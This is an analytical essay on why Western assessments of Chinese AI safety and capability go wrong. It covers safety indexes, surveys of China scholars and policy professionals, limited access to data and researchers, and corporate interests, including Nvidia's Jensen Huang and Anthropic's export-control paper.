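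Chinese companies' low safety grades may reflect real shortcomings. Publishing a safety test lets others find its flaws, and a safety framework that nobody can read cannot reassure anyone. The Future of Life Institute warns that its grading method makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also briefed reviewers on Chinese law so that they would not judge Chinese companies by American and European habits. In the previous edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the institute's staff noted that Chinese rules could give companies stronger baseline accountability on some measures. Reviewers who knew this still gave the Chinese companies low grades, and wrote that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" about highly advanced AI.

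Not answering the institute's survey further hurt some Chinese companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Z.ai responded but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Neither did xAI or Mistral, so failing to respond was not unique to Chinese companies.

### How Western companies kept their own promises

Readers who dismiss Chinese commitments as talk often compare them with Western commitments as written. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models neared dangerous thresholds. Some made pausing conditional on what competitors do. One reviewer thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

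In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received close to that share.

Western safety pledges more often contain a number or a trigger, so they can be visibly broken, and journalists notice when they are. Chinese signatories promised to "strengthen the assessment" of certain risks, which is so vague that hardly any conduct would clearly violate it. Counting broken promises will therefore overrate Chinese reliability, while counting detailed promises will overrate Western reliability.

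Western readings of China also affect how Western companies act. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they favored having the option to slow or pause frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. The belief that Chinese companies would never agree therefore gives American companies a reason not to stop, and nobody has tested that belief.

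### What surveys can show

Surveys would be the most direct evidence of Chinese attitudes to AI safety, but there are few and most cover other topics. In a 2024 Ipsos poll of more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The question was about everyday products, and someone can like a translation app and still fear an engineered virus. Such figures therefore don't prove that Chinese people are unworried about AI, though Western commentators sometimes cite them as proof. Ipsos also warns that its samples in countries such as China are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population.

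A 2016 survey of AI researchers is evidence against the idea that AGI is an American preoccupation. Katja Grace and colleagues asked authors at two leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Among the 352 who responded, the median answer was 28 years for those who had studied as undergraduates in China and 76 years for those who had done so in the United States. The Chinese group was only a fraction of the sample, many of its members may have worked abroad, and the survey long predates ChatGPT. It also measured what researchers expected, not what they wanted, but it gives no support to the view that Chinese scientists regard AGI as science fiction.

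Officials are harder to question, so analysts rely on the documents that officials and their advisers write. In late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the event unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. This ranking fits neither Western reading well, because the think tank took the risk seriously enough to assess it but decided that other risks came first. Less than a year later, TC260's drafters were warning about recursive self-improvement, so official concern may be growing, though two documents from different bodies are too few to establish a trend.

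### How the misreadings arise

Some of the confusion comes from the Chinese word 安全, which means both safety and security. Chinese authorities use it for censorship, hacking, supply chains and runaway AI. The official English title of the July 2025 commitments avoids the ambiguity by using both words. Remler argues that Chinese governance is about political control, and points out that version 2.0 of the framework lists "challenges to existing social order" among its risks. That is accurate, but it also lists nuclear weapons and loss of human control. Human Rights in China likewise warns in its *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) that political requirements are becoming part of technical standards for AI.

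Western assessments can also overrate Chinese caution by counting censorship as safety. A company that spends months training its chatbot to avoid discussing Tiananmen can pass a demanding 安全 (safety or security) assessment without learning whether the model can design a toxin. Anyone who measures caution by the number of registered services or the length of Chinese regulations will overrate China on catastrophic risk.

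An analyst who followed only English-language pledges would also underestimate Chinese companies' participation. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, but 17 companies signed China's domestic commitments that December.

Reading the Chinese texts narrows the apparent difference. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) analyzed 44 American and Chinese government and corporate documents in the original languages, sorting passages by risk and comparing how the two countries treated each one. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and the researchers relied on discussion instead of formally measuring how often coders agreed. Because the study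 compares only what the documents say, it is good evidence against the claim that Chinese institutions ignore these risks, but it doesn't show whether they manage them.

Western readers can also mistake the views of a few well-known scientists for those of China as a whole. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin, both at Tsinghua University, regularly sign joint warnings with Western colleagues. At a meeting in London in April 2026, they and others warned that groups with little technical skill might gain some of the hacking power of states within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Such statements show that eminent Chinese researchers share these fears, but Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on Chinese technology policy, argues that academic debates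 seem to have limited influence on what the government does. Western audiences hear from these scientists more than from officials because the scientists travel, write in English and accept invitations.

Western analysts often look for the kind of evidence that American companies produce. American companies began by writing voluntary safety policies, and states such as California later made some of them compulsory. In China the regulator moved first, and companies had little reason to publish their own policies when they already had to satisfy the state in private. An analyst who searches Chinese company websites for an equivalent of Anthropic's safety policy will find almost nothing, and may conclude that nobody is managing the risks. The regulator has published many documents, though the ones on catastrophic risk do not oblige any company to act.

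## How does limited access to China distort what analysts see?

Analysts of Chinese AI rely on published documents partly because they have few other sources. Foreign scholars, journalists and students have less direct contact with China than in 2018, and in 2026 Beijing began restricting foreign travel by leading AI researchers at private companies. Yet anyone can download many of China's best models, so outsiders may know a lot about what a Chinese company has built but almost nothing about how it makes decisions.

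### The 2018 survey of China scholars

China scholars had shared stories of visa refusals and police visits for years before *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (Greitens and Truex, 2019) reported the first systematic survey of such experiences. In May 2018, Greitens and Truex emailed 1,967 social scientists in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand and Hong Kong who study China, and 562 (29%) completed the questionnaire. The table shows what respondents reported from the previous ten years.

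| Experience | Share of scholars |
|---|---|
| An archive refused entry or withheld material | 21% (26% of those who use archives) |
| An interviewee withdrew without explanation | 17% of those who do interviews or observation |
| Someone contacted a Chinese colleague or friend about the research | 12% |
| Officials questioned the scholar | 9% |
| The scholar had trouble getting a visa | 5% (excluding Chinese citizens) |
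| The scholar suffered brief detention or physical intimidation | 2.5% |
| The scholar believed China had banned them | 2% |

Greitens and Truex concluded that repression was a "rare but real phenomenon" that collectively made research in China harder. Only six scholars reported an outright visa refusal, though consulates often never issued the visa. Many respondents felt that conditions were getting worse, but when the researchers sorted incidents by date, only refusals to provide archival material had clearly increased under Xi Jinping.

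The true rates could be lower, because seven in ten scholars did not reply and those with a bad experience may have been more likely to reply. They could also be higher, because a list based on recent conferences and journals would miss scholars who had stopped studying China after losing access.

Caution was much more common than repression. About 70% agreed that self-censorship is a problem in the field, a judgment about colleagues as well as themselves. In their own work, 49% had described a project differently while in China, 24% had moved a project's focus away from sensitive aspects, and 15.5% had abandoned a project. About 87 people had abandoned a project, compared with 51 whom officials had questioned, but the first figure covers whole careers and the second only ten years.

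Even rare punishment can make scholars cautious because nobody knows exactly what will trigger it. In one survey, two-thirds of scholars thought their research was sensitive, but 57% had never had any of the experiences the survey asked about. *Teaching Chinese Politics in the New Cold War*, a later survey of 144 university teachers, found that 50 worried their course might prevent them from getting a visa, while two had had difficulty getting one. The worry can still be reasonable, because even a small risk matters a great deal to a doctoral student whose thesis depends on a year in Chinese archives. Respondents also said that much of their caution protected Chinese colleagues and interviewees, who faced greater risks than they did.

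The rate of incidents is low partly because scholars are cautious. A scholar who avoids Xinjiang will not encounter the police there, so the rate would fall if everyone chose safer subjects, even if the state had become more repressive. Greitens and Truex suggested that trouble with a single visa may constrain scholars more than a ban, because a banned scholar has no access left to lose.

It is unclear which way limited access distorts the published research. Several survey respondents thought it had made scholars more critical of the Party, because a subject that officials try to hide looks important. Another replied that nobody can know how many papers scholars never submitted. The survey can show that scholars leave some questions unasked, but not what they would have found.

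### What has closed since then

*Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (Ito, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports Truex's view that sustained fieldwork in China has become nearly impossible, especially since 2020. In *Researching China in Hard Times*, Truex wrote that the pandemic had cut short the "shelf life" of a survey. The problem also affects scholars outside the United States. *Researching China from Japan* (Ito, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes occasional cases since the 2010s in which scholars from Japanese institutions went missing or were detained in mainland China.

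China expelled 18 journalists working for American media in 2020, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Foreign journalists in China face lawsuits, intimidation, state-backed trolling attacks* (2022). Washington had just cut the number of Chinese state-media employees it allowed in the United States. Many of the correspondents now cover China from elsewhere. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of China's *Media Freedoms Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 89 of those still in the country in February and March 2026. Police or other officials had obstructed 64% of them, and 77% had lost interviews because the source did not have permission to speak to foreign media. Almost half said that new subjects, including emerging technologies, had become more sensitive in the past year. Reporters are therefore more likely to hear from people with official approval, or from people who have left China and can speak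 freely but whose knowledge may be out of date.

The number of Americans studying in China for academic credit fell from 11,639 in 2018/19 to 211 in 2021/22 and had recovered only to 1,749 by 2023/24, according to Open Doors' *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2026). The decline began before the pandemic, from a peak of nearly 15,000 in 2011/12, according to The PIE News, an international education publication. Chinese state media have reported that China met Xi's target of bringing in 50,000 young Americans, but that target also covers short exchanges.

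Both governments have contributed to the fall in the number of Americans studying in China. Ng (2026) reported in *Should young Americans study in China?* that Washington had suspended the Fulbright program and several language scholarships in mainland China, and that students widely believe spending time there could keep them from getting a security clearance. Americans are still interested in the region, and record numbers studied in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in 2024/25, according to Childs (2026) in *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students*.

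The decline in Americans studying in China will probably affect assessments of the country more in the future than it has so far. Those who studied there in the peak years are now in mid-career, while the tiny groups from the early 2020s are just starting work. But Rosie Levine of the US-China Education Trust told The PIE News that the US government already cannot hire enough Americans with firsthand experience of China.

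Access to data has narrowed less steadily. On April 1, 2023, foreign users lost access to parts of CNKI, a database estimated to hold at least 90% of China's scholarly publications, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* (2023). They could no longer open theses, conference papers, statistical yearbooks or the population census. The Society for Chinese Studies Librarians' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023) attributed the change to new requirements from China's internet regulator. In May 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that American think tanks had helped to prompt such limits by publishing research based on open Chinese sources.

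Most of the CNKI material came back within about a year. *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023), which CNKI's American distributor, East View, published and later updated, lists theses, conference papers, yearbooks and the census as available again by April 2024, but not patents. Foreigners also faced limits on Qichacha and Tianyancha, which hold company records, and on Wind, a financial database, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023). Researchers said they had found ways to continue. For AI, company records may matter more than theses, because analysts use them to trace who owns a data center or a chip importer.

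Official statistics can also disappear. In August 2023 China stopped publishing its youth unemployment rate, which had reached a record 21.3%. It resumed in January 2024 with a new series that left out students, so the old and new figures are not comparable.

Chinese AI researchers are now harder to meet abroad as well. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to leave the country. Some had to hand their passports to their employers, a practice that began at DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Since September 15, the government has also been able to bar people from leaving if it thinks they endanger "industrial or technological security", as The New Indian Express'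 *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported. By October, the approval requirement extended to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to 吳's *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. These rules threaten the contact Western analysts used to have with Chinese engineers at international conferences, where they could talk without going to China.

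American and Chinese laws make contact riskier for both sides. In 2025 Washington put Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which built WuDao 2.0, on its Entity List of organizations that need a license to receive controlled American goods and technology. The listing does not forbid conversation, and published research is exempt. But an American who shares unpublished technical details with a listed laboratory may need a license, so cautious employers have a reason to discourage meetings altogether. In China, a 2023 revision of the counterespionage law extended the definition of spying to cover documents and data related to national security. The number of meetings these rules have prevented is unknown, because people rarely report a decision not to meet.

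### What AI leaves in view

Chinese AI models are easier to inspect than most Chinese institutions, and in some ways easier than American models. CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro without needing permission from anyone in China. DeepSeek also published the size of its V3 model, the number of chips it used and the hours they ran. OpenAI withheld all three for GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety.

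The rest of Chinese AI is much less visible.

| Subject | Evidence open to outsiders | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Weights, technical reports, prices | Training data, failed runs, unreleased models |
| Chips | Customs records, court cases, teardowns | How many chips each company holds |
| Military use | Procurement notices, journal articles | Classified contracts, whether the systems work |
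| Safety | Laws, standards, company pledges | Most companies' test results |

*Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 CSET report on the Chinese military's use of AI, identified 343 AI-related contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records that Chinese military units and state-owned arms makers published in 2020. These contracts are good evidence of what the military buys openly, but they leave out classified purchases and do not show whether the systems work or whether soldiers use them.

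Analysts see some parts of Chinese AI much more clearly than others, so they can easily mistake the part they see for the whole. The reaction to DeepSeek's $5.6 million training-cost figure was one example. Companies also choose what to release, and ByteDance, one of China's leading developers, keeps its strongest models closed, so a tester who tests only open-weight models will miss them.

Limited access probably leads analysts to overestimate Chinese AI capabilities and underestimate how careful Chinese developers are about safety. Analysts mostly see finished models that companies were proud enough to release, while abandoned training runs and chip shortages come to light only through leaks. On safety, outsiders can test a released model but cannot see most of the company's internal work. These errors would reverse if a company had an excellent secret model or neglected its internal safety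 team.

### How to read silence

Analysts also have to decide what it means when they find nothing. Twice in the 1960s, American intelligence assumed that something didn't exist because it had found no evidence of it, and so missed most of a famine and a deployed missile. Analysts now face the same question when they find no record of safety tests at a Chinese company, and the answer depends on how often companies that run such tests don't disclose them.

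Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and then finds no published results. A company that runs no tests will always be silent. The chance that a silent company does run them is therefore

q ÷ (q + 1)

where *q* is the share of testing companies that publish nothing. If *q* is 20%, the chance falls from 50% to 17%. If *q* is 90%, it falls only to 47%. These shares are invented, but American companies are clearly nearer the first and Chinese companies nearer the second. An analyst who applied American habits of disclosure to a Chinese company would treat weak evidence as strong, which is mirror-imaging. The formula also shows that silence should never reassure anyone, because the chance does not rise above 50% for any value of *q*.

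The opposite mistake is to assume that whatever China hides must be large. In 2011 a Georgetown University team led by Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official, studied the tunnels where China's missile forces hide their weapons, and suggested that the country might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads. The tunnels were real, but their length was weak evidence of how many warheads they held. Specialists at the time estimated about 240, and in 2020 the Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 200s. If 240 is right, the signed error was ln(3,000 ÷ 240), or about +2.5, more than twice the size of the error over China's first nuclear test.

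A lack of publications is stronger evidence when it follows a period of openness. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and he correctly inferred that the United States was building a bomb. A similar inference may apply to Chinese computing. Chinese centers used to enter their fastest machines in the Top500, a ranking of the world's supercomputers. By 2024 they had stopped entering new ones, although specialists believed that China had built at least two that would have ranked near the top. Fear of American sanctions and secrecy about capability could explain the change equally well. If Chinese AI laboratories stopped publishing technical reports, analysts would face the same ambiguity.

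### Translation and audience

Authors rarely state which language they read a document in, so it is hard to tell how much Western analysis of Chinese AI rests on translations. Several of the best-known errors began with the misreading of a few Chinese words, including the belief in a national credit score and the interpretation of 通用人工智能 as a race to AGI. Translation projects have corrected some of these errors. DigiChina's translation of the 2017 plan let English readers check Schmidt's dates, but it did not prevent the misreading, even though it came out months before his speech.

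Translators have also given warnings that few people acted on. In November 2024, two months before the panic over R1, ChinaTalk published an English version of an interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Liang said his company lacked advanced chips, not money. Readers of the interview would have known that DeepSeek was ambitious and could use more chips despite its low costs.

Translators choose what to translate. A national plan gets an English version within days, while most provincial notices, court rulings and company job advertisements never get one, so readers of English see more of Beijing's ambitions than of how officials carry them out. Machine translation has made it much easier to read Chinese documents in English, but it doesn't show whether a document is binding or whether whoever wrote it had any power. Without that information, readers can mistake an adviser's essay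 for a policy.

Even from a perfect translation, analysts learn only what a speaker wanted a particular audience to hear. On June 10, 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that its chips were still a generation behind. American and Chinese officials were discussing export controls in London that day, and a company under sanctions has reason to play down its abilities. Speaking to customers at its own conference three months later, Huawei promoted what it called the world's most powerful AI computing clusters. Both statements can be true, because Huawei links many weaker chips together. But an analyst who read only the interview would have thought Huawei much less capable than one who read only the conference speech.

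American executives also tailor their statements to their audiences, but Western analysts can more easily check those statements against accounts from former employees, court filings and investigative reporting. For Chinese companies, analysts often have to rely mostly on public statements.

### Would better access make analysts more accurate?

If poor access causes errors, estimates should be better for models anyone can download than for chip production hidden from outsiders. The record only partly supports this, because access to the models has made disagreements easier to resolve but has not prevented them. Estimates of Kimi K3's lag ranged from about one month to six, even though its weights were open. But analysts could within days trace the difference to the choice of tests, and anyone could run more tests. The dispute over how many AI chips Chinese factories made in 2025 is still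 unsettled a year and a half after Kessler's testimony, because outsiders cannot inspect the factories.

Access to China has not always made observers more accurate. Edgar Snow toured the country during the famine and did not see it, while the CIA analysts who recognized the Sino-Soviet split worked mainly from published speeches. But Liu and Rona-Tas corrected both the myth of a national social credit score and the reaction against it by studying one city closely. Snow saw what his hosts arranged for a famous visitor, whereas a long local study depends less on any one host. A day at an AI company's headquarters is closer to Snow's tour, since the company decides whom visitors meet.

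Hosts can also influence analysts after a visit, because analysts who want to return have a reason to be polite. In Greitens and Truex's 2018 survey, most scholars accepted choosing their words carefully in China, but all rejected changing their findings. Scholars who had changed their findings would report the same view, and the survey did not check whether respondents' findings were accurate. It also sampled social scientists in general, not people who assess AI.

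Researchers could test the effect of limited access directly by asking analysts with and without recent experience of China to forecast the same events, then comparing their errors. This may eventually become possible because fewer students are going to China, so analysts who have never lived there will begin to forecast alongside older colleagues who have. Researchers would then have to separate the effect of living in China from the effects of age and experience.

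## Do careers, funding and commercial interests push assessments in one direction?

Two analysts with the same evidence may report it differently if one hopes for a government job and the other works for a chip company. Such motives are hard to measure, and the best data are on careers in Washington, where professionals report some pressure to sound tough on China.

### Pressure to sound tough

In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed American foreign policy professionals about China. They emailed 7,841 people listed on the websites of 102 think tanks and nongovernmental organizations, and 495 (6.3%) completed the questionnaire between August and October 2023. Two-thirds of respondents worked for a think tank or similar organization, 43% had government experience and 27% had some expertise in East Asia.

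At the end of their survey, Cerny and Truex asked whether respondents or their colleagues had ever experienced social pressure to express certain views on China policy. About 22% (108 people) said yes, 71% said no and 7% declined to answer. The question didn't specify a direction, but of the roughly 75 examples people described, 60 involved pressure to be more critical of China, which is 12% of the sample. If the people who gave no example had similar experiences, the share would be about 17%. Cerny and Truex wrote in their abstract that roughly a fourth had noted pressure to be more critical, which is higher than their count supports. The low response rate adds uncertainty, because people with a grievance may have been more willing to take part.

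About a third of the quarter of the sample with the least confrontational views reported pressure, compared with 16% of the quarter with the most confrontational views.

Cerny and Truex also ran an experiment within the survey, in which a random half of respondents had to type their names before answering while the rest stayed anonymous. If professionals hide mild views, the named group should have given tougher answers. Across the whole sample it did not, apart from weak evidence that named respondents were more likely to call China an enemy. Among people who reported pressure, those who gave their names were more likely to call China an enemy, to want it contained quickly and to support defending Taiwan. The differences were roughly a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale.

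That subgroup result was exploratory, so it needs replicating. Cerny and Truex also asked about pressure only after some respondents had typed their names, which may have affected who reported pressure. Some people quit when asked for their names. Cerny and Truex think most of them had friendlier views of China, in which case the experiment understated the effect.

Private opinion was milder than public debate suggests. More than nine in ten anonymous respondents opposed declaring a new Cold War, and only about a third thought the United States had to contain China rapidly. Cerny and Truex's 55 interviews help explain the difference. One interviewee described "hawkflation", in which a colleague whose views are a five on a ten-point scale of toughness talks like a seven. More often, people with moderate views opened by acknowledging the threat from China so that officials would listen to the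 rest of what they had to say. Someone who reads only the opening statements will overestimate how alarmed these professionals are.

Some pressure ran the other way. A few respondents said people had asked them to tone down their rhetoric, and one described an unwritten expectation in global development work to favor cooperation. Other interviewees recalled that critics of China had been the outsiders when free trade was popular. Several people who favored a tougher policy thought Washington still underestimated the threat. Cerny and Truex disclosed that they are Democrats whose public views on China tend to be less confrontational. They sent their invitations from an address at the Carter Center, a nonprofit that helped fund the study, and this may have affected who replied.

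One interviewee said that funders first want to know whether a think tank is influential, and that influence requires good relations with policymakers, which discourages criticism of either party. Others thought that people exaggerated Chinese military spending, or the likelihood of an early invasion of Taiwan, to win support for larger American defense budgets. Cerny and Truex did not compare think tanks' publications with their donors, so their study cannot show that funding changed any conclusion. They also did not test whether worries about security clearances change conclusions, though students' fear that time in China will prevent them from getting a clearance may keep some knowledgeable people out of government.

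The survey covered opinions on policy, not estimates of AI. An analyst may call China a serious threat in a briefing and still give a careful figure for its chip output. The pressure that Cerny and Truex measured is therefore better evidence of bias in tone, and in which experts are heard, than of bias in the numbers.

### Who gains from which claim?

Commercial interests in Chinese AI are larger than career interests, but most of the organizations involved could gain from estimates in either direction.

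| Organization | Gain if China looks close or dangerous | Gain if China looks far behind |
|---|---|---|
| US AI laboratories | Government support, lighter regulation, controls on rivals | Confidence of customers and investors |
| Nvidia | Evidence that chip controls have failed | Confidence that Huawei is no threat |
| Export-control officials | A case for more staff and tighter rules | Evidence that the rules work |
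| Defense contractors | Larger military AI budgets | Little |
| Chinese AI companies | Customers, investment and prestige | Less reason for new sanctions |
| Western firms with business in China | Evidence that restrictions are futile | Evidence that restrictions are unnecessary |

Kessler's estimate of Huawei's 2025 chip output was too low by a factor of four, which fits an official's interest in showing that export controls work. But in the same hearing he told Congress that China was catching up quickly.

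American technology companies have mostly used the claim that China is close. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects examples from 2017 onward. That year, according to the *New Yorker*, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. Altman's claim also fits badly with the AI plan China published in 2017, which was mainly about applying AI across the economy.

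Companies have often cited Chinese competition to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors in 2018 while testifying about the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook users' data. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

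Defense suppliers and investors have also invoked the race with China. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published an essay that called for a trillion-dollar expansion of American computing and energy capacity to beat China. Shortly afterward he started a hedge fund that invests in chips, data centers and energy companies and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

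Aschenbrenner may have believed his essay and invested accordingly, so his investments don't prove that he adjusted his forecast to suit his fund. Altman's claim is more suspect because it came with a request for funding and described a specific project for which no evidence has appeared. Transformer discloses an interest of its own. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds CSET and the RAND Corporation, two of the institutions that the article describes as shaping the controls. If anything, its criticism of organizations with the same funder is a sign of independence.

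People who want less confrontation can also benefit from the claim that China is close. Graylin, who spent decades building American businesses in China, accuses AI laboratories and their investors of promoting the race to get government money and lighter regulation. He puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months and treats this as evidence that withholding chips does not work. Epoch AI's scores that spring implied that the best Chinese model was five to six and a half months behind. Graylin's lower estimate suits his argument, although someone with his background could also have leaned toward calling China too far behind to be a threat.

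### Jensen Huang on China

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has the most obvious financial interest in the debate over export controls. On May 21, 2025, he told reporters in Taiwan that "the export control was a failure" (Axios, 2025). He said the controls had spurred Chinese competitors and cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50% in four years. A week later he told investors that China's AI market was worth $50 billion and effectively closed to American companies.

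On November 5, 2025, Huang told the *Financial Times* that "China is going to win the AI race". He contrasted China's energy subsidies with the prospect of 50 new sets of rules in American states. Later that day he issued a milder statement that China was "nanoseconds behind", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). A month later he said that Nvidia was "generations ahead" of China in AI chips, but warned against assuming that China could not manufacture (Fortune, 2025).

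These statements are compatible, because a country that is behind in chips could still win in AI through cheap energy and fast adoption. But each was convenient when Huang made it. Claiming a close race supported his case against state regulation, and claiming a large lead in chips reassures anyone worried that Huawei will replace Nvidia. Within hours, Huang qualified his claim that China would win, so it is poor evidence of what he expected. Nolan (2025) pointed out that Huang may have a vested interest but that other people have also said China may be catching up.

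Huang's figure for Nvidia's market share was roughly right, since IDC put it at 55% for 2025. But Nvidia's loss of share does not show that export controls failed. Washington designed them to slow Chinese AI, and they could leave Chinese laboratories with far less compute than they wanted even if Nvidia lost half its Chinese market.

Later events have complicated Huang's argument that American rules shut Nvidia out of China. Washington licensed sales of the H200 chip, but Nvidia reported that Chinese restrictions kept it from selling all that the licenses allowed (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping them. Beijing has therefore been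 closing the market too, though Huang could reply that American controls persuaded it to, which would be hard to disprove.

On December 1, 2026, Huang told two House committees in prepared remarks that restricting American suppliers would leave Huawei a protected home market and repeat "the same mistake we made with 5G". The committees were investigating whether Nvidia's safeguards had let chips reach China illegally, but had not established that this had happened. Days earlier, The Star's *Jensen Huang's return steadies Nvidia* (2026) reported that such investigations were weighing on Nvidia's business in China and Southeast Asia. Huang's position in December was much the same as in May 2025, even though Washington had since allowed H200 sales and Huawei had admitted that it could not meet demand. This is a better reason to be suspicious of his argument than the fact that he sells chips.

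### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic, an Nvidia customer, takes the opposite side on chip sales. Its *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its export controls and American models lead China's by 12 to 24 months. In the other, Chinese models stay only a few months behind, and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI.

Anthropic argued that Chinese laboratories have talented researchers but too little compute, and that they stay close to American laboratories by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. It asked Washington to stop these practices and to promote exports of American AI. Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese rivals had less compute, if distillation became clearly illegal and if foreign customers bought American models. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China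 as a now-or-never moment for Washington* called the timing of Anthropic's paper "no coincidence". But companies usually publish policy papers when they hope to influence a decision, so the timing shows that Anthropic was lobbying, not that it was wrong.

Jeffrey Ding replied about two weeks later in his newsletter, ChinAI. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he compared the company's confidence to religious dogma and disputed seven assumptions.

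| Assumption Ding attributes to Anthropic | Ding's reply |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI will arrive within two years, so only this period matters | The expected date keeps moving |
| New capabilities will spread almost immediately | Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades |
| If its models are nearly as good, China will win on adoption | Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate |
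| Either the US leads or authoritarian AI prevails | American companies already build on Chinese models |
| Beijing would have had first access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos | Partly valid, but the relevant Chinese rule is ambiguous |
| Chinese laboratories depend on large-scale distillation | Anthropic settled a book-piracy case for $1.5 billion and is a poor accuser |
| A close race discourages safety | A large American lead would not necessarily be safer |

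Ding's first point is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic's two dates are consistent. He asked why its date for transformative AI had slipped from 2026 to 2028. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted in January 2025 that such systems would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic later wrote that it expected them to have arrived by 2028. The end of 2027 will be a fair time to judge Amodei's forecast.

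The most important disagreement is about how fast AI spreads, because that determines how much a lead of a year or two matters. Anthropic claimed that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding replied that the company's evidence came from a discussion of the war in Ukraine, and that electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also cited a small software team at OpenAI that let AI write all its code and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up the results.

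According to Graylin's article, American security approval for a military AI system can take more than 12 months, and reports suggest that planners of operations against Iran used a Claude model that was 20 months old. This supports Ding's view that adoption is slow even when a military wants the technology. But Graylin thinks Chinese agencies face far fewer testing delays, which would make Anthropic's fears about China more plausible than Ding allows.

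Anthropic's best example is Firefox, whose developers gained access to Mythos Preview and then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. So AI can have large effects within weeks when one organization controls the software and can check the results. Fixing software this way is easier than reorganizing an army, but it is also close to what a hacker does.

One of Ding's readers objected that he had not taken seriously the prospect of very rapid progress, including AI that improves itself. Ding had mentioned the possibility and meant his OpenAI example to answer it, but three engineers using a 2026 model are weak evidence about much stronger systems. Ding's history of older technologies is the better guide if organizations must still change by ordinary human means. But electricity could not design its own wiring or train the workers who used it, and if AI can do much of the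 work of adopting AI, that history will make progress look slower than it turns out to be.

Anthropic's case for export controls is stronger than Ding's reply suggests. Critics warn that controls push China to build its own chips and find more efficient methods. Anthropic answered that Beijing had been spending heavily on chips for years before the controls, that discovering better algorithms also takes compute, and that executives at Chinese laboratories themselves name scarce compute as a main constraint. These points don't rule out that the controls speed up China's chip industry somewhat. Ding's deeper objection is that controls with this effect look much worse if AI takes a decade or more to change the balance of power.

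Ding replied to Anthropic's complaint about distillation by bringing up the company's settlement over pirated books. The settlement may make the complaint hypocritical, but it is irrelevant to whether Chinese companies train on American models. Ding also referred readers to another writer's argument that Anthropic's broad language could hurt American AI developers, which is a better objection to the policy.

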